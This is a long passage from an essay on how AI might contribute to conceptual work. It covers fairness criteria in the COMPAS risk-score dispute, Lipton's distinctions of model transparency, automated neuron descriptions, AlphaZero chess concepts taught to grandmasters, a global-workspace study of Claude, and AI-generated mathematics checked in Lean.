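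Both sides had their sums right, but they were answering different questions. A judge who sees a rating wants to know how likely this defendant is to reoffend. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to call him dangerous anyway. Each question leads to its own fairness criterion, a precise condition that a decision rule must meet to count as fair between groups. To state the criteria, we need four quantities for each group:

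- the base rate, *p*: the share of the group who reoffend;
- the positive predictive value, PPV: the share of people rated high risk who reoffend;
- the false positive rate, FPR: the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating; and
- the false negative rate, FNR: the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk rating.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines predictive parity as equal positive predictive values across groups, and error rate balance as equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. COMPAS roughly meets the first criterion and clearly fails the second.

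### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that this was no accident. In any group, the tool correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the people and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. So

(1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing by 1 − *p* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

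If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Since only 60% of the people it flags reoffend, it also flags about 233 of the 500 who don't, or 47%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them and 140 of the 700 who don't, or 20%.

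The tool could lower the first group's false positive rate to 20% at the same positive predictive value (PPV), but only by missing 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. A better tool might have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups, but a flagged person would then have a 78% chance of reoffending in the first group and 60% in the second. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal PPVs had to have unequal error rates.

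Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% reoffend.
2. People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

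Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its members who don't reoffend, and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The second and third conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. The exception is a tool that predicts perfectly, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, because then the fraction on the left is undefined. The result applies to human judges as well as computer programs.

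After these proofs, nobody could reasonably demand that Northpointe meet all the criteria at once, or treat a failure to meet one as proof of carelessness. That is a lasting gain, even though Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend how to handle the conflict between the criteria.

### Which steps could AI have taken?

People had to notice the clash, state the criteria, prove that they conflict and decide which of them matters, and for whom.

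A language model with the Broward County table could work out every rate in seconds, and anyone could check the arithmetic. Making the table was harder. The journalists obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, with errors in about 4% of a random sample. They also had to think to look separately at defendants who didn't reoffend. AI could have helped with much of this. People could have checked its work against the court records, and would have needed to, since even the journalists made a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the way they assembled the data raised the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the PPVs but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

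Court records can't show whether an arrest is the right thing to count. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the groups will have different base rates even if they behave identically.

Stating the criteria meant turning "equally predictive" into an exact condition, and there is more than one way to do that. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. For example, a tool might flag everyone with a score of 60% or 80%, and both scores might be accurate in both groups. If most flagged people in one group score 60% and most in the other score 80%, the PPVs will differ. A language model could probably find this distinction, and a reader can check the example.

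It is harder to check whether a criterion has anything to do with fairness. Chouldechova set aside statistical parity, which requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, because she found it hard to justify for predicting crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses this criterion, under the name demographic parity, as one of its two measures of fairness.

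The proofs would have been the easiest part to hand to AI. Chouldechova's formula takes a few lines of algebra to derive, which any competent reader or a program such as Lean could check, though nobody seems to have published a machine-checked version of either theorem. The closest machine-checked result is in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which shows that no ranking of a model's inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are closely correlated. Its Lean proof contains 305 theorems and lemmas, and one of its 54 files deals with fairness audits.

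*EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project that uses AI to translate papers in economics and computing into Lean. Its partial translation of a 2004 paper on dividing goods fairly took 80,496 lines of code. The project lists 48 items for human review and marks none of them as reviewed. Even if the translation were perfect, people would still have to judge whether the definitions capture fairness. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) warns that a company might tell a judge it had "mathematically proven" its algorithm fair.

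AI would have saved little time on the proofs, because several groups of researchers found the conflict independently within about a year of the journalists' report. Ten years later, people still disagree about which criterion should take priority.

### Ways round the proof

Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires the scores to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on them to have equal error rates. Both conditions can hold because they apply to different outputs. But Chouldechova's formula implies that decisions with equal error rates must still have unequal PPVs when base rates differ, so Northpointe's complaint would then apply to the decisions.

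It may also be enough to meet the criteria approximately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small differences between groups and found many models that nearly met all the criteria. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that the conflict also holds for approximate versions of their conditions, because that proof concerns what happens as the permitted differences shrink towards zero and does not rule out tools with moderate differences.

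Better prediction can make the conflict much milder. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool could have false positive rates of 33% and 27%, false negative rates of 38% and 32%, and positive predictive values of 66% and 62%. No gap is larger than six percentage points, whereas COMPAS had gaps of about 20 points in both error rates. The tool would have to classify 71% of white defendants correctly, compared with 67% for COMPAS. Mathematics can't determine whether a six-point gap is small enough, so someone still has to decide.

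Theorists are still extending the original results. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of criteria instead of one fixed combination. It also shows that when base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from the data, both overall and within each outcome class, leaves nothing that can predict the outcome. AI could search for such results and for workarounds, since people can check the mathematics.

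### What language models do with fairness

Researchers have done little to test whether AI can help with the final choice between definitions. Most existing work has models apply a definition that people have already picked, or looks at which definition the models' answers fit.

*FairAgent* (2025) is an example of the first kind. It describes agents that build a prediction model while keeping unfairness below a set limit. In one test, the agents used records of 48,842 people to build a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They had to keep the gap between groups at about 0.05, measured by either demographic parity or equal error rates. Anyone who wants another criterion has to change the code, so the agents save engineering work but don't help anyone decide which definition of fairness to use.

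For the second kind, researchers mostly use problems about dividing goods. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) tested 11 models on whether a person's share was fair. Most followed proportionality, the rule that each of *n* people should get at least 1/*n* of the total value as that person sees it. Larger models distinguished more sharply between notions of fairness, while the smallest barely did so. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) had models divide resources themselves and found that their divisions did not match people's preferences. The models also failed to use money to even out an unequal division. Some gave very different results when they could choose from a menu of divisions instead of proposing their own, so they aren't yet a good guide to which idea of fairness is right.

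Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can argue well for one criterion over another in a conflict like the one over COMPAS. Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated critiques suggests a way to do it. Researchers could give several models and several philosophers the claim that a risk score is unfair unless its false positive rates are equal across groups, ask each for their best objection, and have experts rate the objections without knowing who wrote them. The ratings would show whether models can contribute to the debate, though not which criterion is right.

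A model could also follow rules that experts have written. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) contains a flowchart for choosing a fairness measure and applies it to predicting reoffending. Because reoffending rates differ between the groups, the flowchart leads to a tool that gives probabilities rather than labels, and then to comparing the groups by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender.

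On a closely related measure, the journalists found that COMPAS scored 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black ones. COMPAS would therefore more or less pass the flowchart's test, which doesn't take into account the complaint of the defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged. The example also assumes that equity "is not required for recidivism models". An AI could follow every arrow correctly and still only repeat a moral judgement that the flowchart's designers had made.

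### Leaving the choice to those affected

One view is that the people affected by the decisions should choose the fairness criterion. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and on this view neither a statistician nor an AI has special authority over it.

People outside the field also care about things that the experts' criteria leave out, which supports this view. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no training in AI what would make a credit-rating program fair, and helped them turn their answers into precise criteria. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the participants produced 47 criteria. Only 15 of these simply applied an existing measure. Another eight combined existing measures, six used new measures of the outcomes, and 18 concerned how the program reached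 its decisions. For example, one participant wanted credit history to count most, and gender and age not to count at all. The dispute over COMPAS was entirely about outcomes, so neither predictive parity nor error rate balance would have satisfied this person.

But the people affected disagree too. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people to choose which of 20 facts about loan applicants the program must not discriminate on. At least one person chose each fact except the size of the loan. Twenty-one chose gender, and 15 chose whether the applicant had a telephone. The disagreement would probably be worse in a courtroom, because decisions there affect future victims as well as defendants.

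People may also choose something that works against what they want. Several participants in both studies thought a program would be fairer if it never saw an applicant's gender. But when Broward County used the same COMPAS test for men and women, ignoring gender made women look more dangerous than they were. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high-risk reoffended, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. Someone who wanted to protect women might change her mind on hearing this, so the people affected choose better when they have heard the arguments first.

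AI could present those arguments, but it could also steer people. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) cites evidence that the public interprets the same fairness measure differently depending on how it is explained. An AI that could predict which explanation would lead a jury of citizens to favour predictive parity would face the same difficulty as Carlsmith's adviser, which can't avoid influencing people by how it phrases things. As a precaution, supporters of each criterion could approve its explanation before the citizens read it.

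### Settling it by argument

Others think some choices are better than others. The philosopher Robert Long, in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. If he is right, the theorems don't force anyone to give up part of fairness, because one of the conflicting criteria isn't part of it.

A counterexample supports his conclusion. Suppose that in the group of 1,000 where the tool wrongly flags 233 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, the police arrest another 500 members, all harmless, and the tool rates every one as low risk. The group's false positive rate falls from 47% to 23%, close to the other group's 20%. Yet the 233 people wrongly flagged are no better off, and the police have arrested 500 people for no good reason. So closing the gap in false positive rates doesn't always make things fairer.

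The example counts strongly against defining fairness as equal false positive rates, but it doesn't refute the defendants' complaint. Chouldechova calculates the effect of unequal error rates when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. If the rating meant 12 extra months in prison, Black defendants in Broward County who weren't going to reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who weren't going to reoffend (12 × (0.45 − 0.23)). Those Black defendants would have a grievance whether or not we call the tool unfair. If a high-risk rating instead led to help with staying out of trouble, being wrongly rated high-risk could be an advantage. Which errors matter therefore depends on how the court uses the score.

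Some arguments settle less than they seem to because they define "unfair" at the start. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) defines unfairness as discrimination that is wrong unless something outweighs it, and invites readers who disagree with this definition to treat its claims as being only about discrimination. Such a reader could accept every step and still think a score unfair for some other reason.

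Argument can rule out a bad definition, show how a criterion would affect particular people, and reveal when two sides are using a word differently. Models can already help with some of this, and people can check each point. The remaining question is mostly how to weigh harm to one person against harm to another.

Chouldechova cites estimates that releasing someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly flagging someone who doesn't. If the ratio is *r*, a court minimises the total cost by flagging everyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + *r*). That threshold is about 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at 15, and the lower threshold would probably include nearly every defendant in Broward County. An AI could calculate how many people of each race a court would detain at either ratio. It could also point out if an estimate left out the harm of detention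 to an innocent person, who may lose a job or a home.

There may be a best ratio that everyone would accept after enough argument, but nothing in the last ten years suggests that people are close to finding it, and courts have to decide cases in the meantime. A simple vote wouldn't be fair either, since most voters don't expect to be defendants and might accept very many false positives. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), where people negotiated over criteria for credit decisions, one participant refused to "consider the fairness among bad people". The participant meant people who really were bad credit risks, but voters could easily take the same attitude to anyone under arrest.

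It seems best to leave the choice to an accountable body that includes people likely to face such scores, after it hears the strongest arguments people and AI can produce. A defendant disadvantaged by the choice can then demand reasons from someone with the power to change the rule.

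## Transparency and whether AI can give people new concepts

When researchers began to ask for transparent AI systems, meaning ones that people can understand, few had defined what they were asking for. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called one model interpretable and another a black box without explaining the difference. He concluded that "interpretable" covered several distinct ideas.

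### What a rejected applicant might want to know

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants. Everyone starts with 600 points and loses 20 for each late payment and 2 for each percentage point of debt ratio (the share of their credit limit they have used). The bank lends to anyone with at least 500 points. Ana has three late payments and a debt ratio of 40%, so she scores 600 − 60 − 80 = 460, and the bank turns her down.

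Lipton's distinctions separate four things that Ana, or someone acting for her, might have:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. Ana can do this with a pencil, but she couldn't if the formula had 3,000 inputs.
- Decomposability: each input, number and step has a meaning in plain words, such as "a late payment costs 20 points".
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the procedure that produced the model. For simple formulas like this one, statisticians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. They can't do this for large neural networks.
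- Post-hoc explanation: someone gives Ana useful information about the decision without showing her how the model works. For example, the bank might tell her that she would have got the loan with two fewer late payments.

Lipton counts the first three as kinds of transparency. People give post-hoc explanations for their decisions, although nobody can follow the workings of their brains. Such explanations can be misleading. If the bank trained a program to write explanations that reduced complaints, the program would learn to give reasons that applicants accept, whether or not those reasons had affected the decision.

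These distinctions show that simple types of model aren't always easier to understand than neural networks, though people often assume they are. A formula with thousands of inputs isn't simulatable, and one with obscure inputs isn't decomposable. Even a formula whose parts have plain meanings can mislead. Lipton points out that a model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age and weak immunity.

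The three kinds of transparency have been a lasting gain, even though nobody has settled what "interpretability" means. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) both use them, and so does *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which limits the depth of its decision trees so that people can still work through them. That paper also calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept", ten years after Lipton did.

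People's revisions of Lipton's definitions have not always improved them. The 2019 survey arranges them in a hierarchy in which every simulatable model is also decomposable, which is false on Lipton's own definitions. Suppose the bank told Ana only that her score was 600 − 20*a* − 2*b*, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 40, and kept the meaning of *a* and *b* secret. The model would be simulatable, because she could do the whole calculation, but not decomposable, because she wouldn't know what the inputs meant. A language model might well find a counterexample like this one, and a reader can check it in a minute.

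### Descriptions written and scored by models

Nobody can work through a large language model with a pencil, so researchers have tried to understand its parts. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this for GPT-2, an older model from their employer, OpenAI. A neuron in such a model is a small unit that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model reads. Their method has three steps:

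1. GPT-4 sees passages of text along with the neuron's activations, and describes what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each point.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The closer they match, the higher the description scores.

In its announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the neuron descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples to a description, saw how the neuron responded to them, and revised the description. In the Counterexample Game, a model also had to judge whether each case was a real counterexample. Here the neuron's activation shows whether the description got the case wrong, and GPT-4 can use that result to correct it.

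Researchers have since made the method cheaper and extended it. Many now describe "features", patterns of activity that may involve many neurons. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one system cut the cost by a factor of about 150 by using open models and replacing these detailed predictions with a simpler detection test. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies a similar yes-or-no test to models that read images as well as text. In early results, descriptions scored about 0.2 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the model writing them could also see which parts of an image had drawn the system's attention. *SAGE* (2025) and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describe agents that take over more of the process. In the second paper, the agents propose, test and refine explanations.

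### Why a high score isn't understanding

A description can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a feature responds only to payday loans, which one text in a thousand mentions, and a model describes it as responding to personal debt. A test uses 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. The description fits all 100 texts that activate the feature and five that don't, so it classifies 97.5% of them correctly. But in 100,000 ordinary texts, the description would fit the 100 that activate the feature and about 5,000 that don't, so only about 2% of the texts it fits would activate the feature. The description is far too broad, but this barely lowers its score because the test contains only five texts that fit the description without activating the feature.

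Patterns in the test data can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines these structural shortcuts. For example, if the most active word were always in the middle of the test passage, a scorer could do fairly well by guessing the middle word and ignoring the description.

Even an accurate description may be of a part that has no important effect. A neuron in a lending model might respond to late payments without affecting any decision, so Ana would still be turned down if someone switched it off. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions by checking whether a neuron responded to all and only the texts that fitted its description, and whether changing the neuron's activity had the effect the description implied. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons'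 activity had little or none of the implied effect.

Better descriptions may pass both tests, but someone still has to work out how they fit together. The largest version of GPT-2 has 307,200 of these neurons, so at one minute per description, a researcher would need 5,120 hours to read them all, or about two and a half working years. By the end she would have forgotten most of them, and she still wouldn't know how the neurons work together to produce a sentence. An AI could summarise the descriptions, but the score doesn't measure whether she understands the summary either.

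A description can score well even if no person understands it, because one model writes it and another uses it. If the two models shared a shorthand that people couldn't read, a description could still get a perfect score. *Multimodal Model Diffing* treats its score only as a "lightweight proxy" for confidence in the description.

A test of understanding would have to involve people. Researchers could give one group of loan officers descriptions of a lending model's parts, give another group none, and ask both to predict how the model would treat new applicants. If the first group predicted no better than the second, the descriptions wouldn't have given the officers a usable understanding of the model, however well the descriptions had scored.

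### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Chess grandmasters have taken a test of roughly this kind. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts nevertheless had counterparts in the program's internal activity. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

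When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues compared its internal activity along the preferred line with its activity along worse lines. They treated a concept as a direction in that activity, a list of weights *v* such that, at each step they compared,

*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻,

where *z*⁺ is the activity on the preferred line and *z*⁻ the activity on a worse one. For instance, if three numbers described the activity, and they were (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 1, 1) on the worse one, the weights (0, 1, 0) would separate the two. Among the weights that worked, Schut and colleagues looked for those with the smallest total size, which leaves out irrelevant information. They also reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

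Schut and colleagues first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They trained another network on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it learned to choose AlphaZero's moves better than it did from random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games, which left about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

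One surviving concept appears in a position where White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would capture with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen away and regroups on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure and gives Black time, but no other plan keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues recruited four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. Each solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small but regard the result as a proof of concept.

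Another weakness, besides the small number of players, is that the study apparently had no control for the grandmasters, though it did for the student network, which also trained on random positions. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would have improved about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Practice with this kind of puzzle would make improvement more likely, and so would an easier second set. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the chosen concepts. If they had improved just as much, it would have meant that the players had learned AlphaZero's general style, or had simply got better at solving puzzles.

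The players' comments provide some further evidence. In the version published in 2025, Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters seemed to understand and appreciate the plans, and that the new concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suspect that people learn too rigidly which ideas belong in which positions, whereas AlphaZero never formed those habits.

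People use many concepts they can't define. They can recognise cases of knowledge, for example, although philosophers have never agreed on a definition of it. So the players could have gained new concepts even though Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and taught them through examples instead. If a grandmaster can recognise when to regroup in a new position, she has at least part of a concept. She understands it better if she can also explain why regrouping works there and would fail in a similar position, but a puzzle score alone can't show that. The idea would be a lasting gain only if the players also kept using it in their games or taught it to others.

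The result depended on both AlphaZero and people. AlphaZero, which was not designed to teach, supplied plans that human players would have been unlikely to find. People decided what to count as a concept and designed the search and the filters. If the ideas have become part of human chess, people brought them in.

The task was also much easier in chess than it would be in philosophy. Schut and colleagues could assume that AlphaZero's preferred line was better because AlphaZero wins games, and they could check whether a player had found the same move. An AI's notion of fairness would have no comparable record of success to support it. If the AI's judgments about fairness differed from people's, the difference might be an insight or a mistake, and learning to predict those judgments wouldn't show which it was.

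As models get stronger, more of what they use may be unfamiliar to people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers, which process a position first, represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may contain new ideas worth teaching, or only calculations that help the program but not people.

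### A theory of the brain applied to Claude

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used a concept from neuroscience to study the inside of a language model. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our being aware of them. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude has something that works similarly.

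The research started with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words the model's internal activity at some point makes it more likely to produce, immediately or later, and lists them for a person to read. The estimate uses an average over a thousand varied prompts, so it picks out ideas the model is generally ready to put into words.

For example, the model has to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the lens shows it halfway through the processing. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such swaps changed the answer as expected 70% of the time across 50 questions with a similar hidden step. The descriptions of GPT-2's neurons had failed this sort of causal test.

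A workspace should also let many processes use the same information. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to fit China. In a larger set of tests that also covered animals, months and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the evidence for sharing is good for only some kinds of idea.

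Other tasks bypassed the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The concept that organised all of this came from people. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that much of the work was inspired by a model of the brain developed by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux. The researchers used the theory to choose which properties to test for, and Claude was the object of study, as a brain might have been.

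The experiments still did more than apply an existing name to a new object. The lens selects for ideas the model can report, so the model was expected to be able to report them. But the lens's design didn't guarantee that the model would also reason with those ideas or use one of them for several purposes, so the tests of those abilities could have failed.

The results also changed the borrowed concept. In the brain, the workspace is closely associated with signals that travel back and forth between regions, whereas Claude processes each word in a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore claim only that Claude's workspace and the brain's share many functions. They also suggest calling a task automatic for a language model if the model can do it without the workspace, though they admit that this only partly matches what is automatic for people. The experiments show which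 tasks this definition covers, although a psychologist might have proposed it without them.

Some of the conceptual work happened through argument between people. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the Anthropic researchers, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Experiments could answer some of these questions, but they can't settle whether having such a workspace would make anything conscious in the sense of having experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

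The lens is limited as a way to learn new concepts from AI because its basic form finds only ideas that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases, but these still express the model's activity in existing words. If Claude had an idea as hard to name as AlphaZero's regrouping plan, the lens might miss it or show only a few loosely related words. Schut and colleagues' method can find such ideas, but it relies on a record of better and worse moves.

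### Who has to understand

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* defines transparency as a "human-level understanding" of a model's inner workings, and the 2019 survey defines a simulatable model as one that can be thought through "strictly" by a human. By these definitions, a system that only other AIs understand isn't transparent, though an AI can write the explanation that helps a person understand it.

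Transparency also depends on the person. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that how simple a model must be depends on its user. The bank's engineers may understand a lending model that Ana can't. The bank could truthfully call the model transparent to them, but this wouldn't help Ana find out why the bank turned her down.

Someone could accept that transparency by definition requires human understanding, which AI can't replace, and still argue that people need something other than transparency. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of it. An AI inspector might catch and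 correct such a fault, making patients safer even if nobody at the hospital understood how the model worked.

The hospital would need a reason to trust the inspector, but a good record might be enough. People rely on thermometers without knowing how they work, because others have compared them with known temperatures. Similarly, the hospital could plant known faults in models and see how many the inspector found. The results would be weaker evidence of whether the inspector can find faults that nobody has thought of, and those are the faults for which people would most want to understand the model themselves.

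Human understanding is more necessary when people need to challenge a decision. Suppose two of Ana's three late payments belong to another customer with the same name. If the bank tells her which payments it counted, she can point out the mistake, and her corrected score is 500, just enough for the loan. An AI adviser could help by asking her about each payment and writing the appeal. She might even get the loan without learning how the score works. But she would have to understand the adviser's questions, since she may be the only one who can answer them, and the bank's model would be no more transparent to her than before.

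By this definition, an explanation makes a system transparent to Ana only if she understands it, so people have a role that AI can't take over. But AI might still do some of the conceptual work on transparency. An AI that read the literature might have drawn Lipton's distinctions, or noticed that a person can work through a formula without knowing what its inputs mean. People could check either result by reading it. But researchers would have to test loan applicants to find out whether an AI's explanations had made a lending model transparent to them.

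## Mathematical and scientific results that people do not yet understand

AI can now give mathematicians a proof that is almost certainly correct but none of them can explain. Mathematicians often get new concepts from studying a proof, even though proving a theorem isn't itself conceptual work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. If an AI's proof contains such an idea, people gain the concept only when someone finds it in the proof.

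### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They concern 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that the company had given the model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

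About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the other results might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error broke an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

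Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the one about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The number theorist Dongryul Kim used a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, the result spared him some technical difficulties in his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. So mathematicians can start using a theorem before they know why it is true, though Kim's work now depends on a proof that nobody had yet verified.

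### What Lean can and can't check

Lean checks, step by step, that a conclusion follows from stated definitions and axioms. It can't check whether the definitions capture the intended idea, whether the result matters, or whether anyone understands why it holds.

A correct proof can prove the wrong statement. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone writes it in Lean as follows: for every number *n*, there are primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *n*, that differ by at most 2. Euclid showed that there is always a prime *p* greater than *n*. If *q* is the same prime, the difference is 0, which is at most 2, so Lean would accept the proof. But the person forgot to require that *p* and *q* be different, so the proof does not establish anything about twin primes.

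People can catch this mistake by reading the formal statement, which is easy if the statement is short and uses definitions that others have already checked. One of OpenAI's main results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how primes are distributed. The Lean statement of this result takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. A statement with many new definitions is harder to check. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems.

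A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a wrong proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which can't be right, because it equals −1 when *x* is 0 and the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the written proof was correct.

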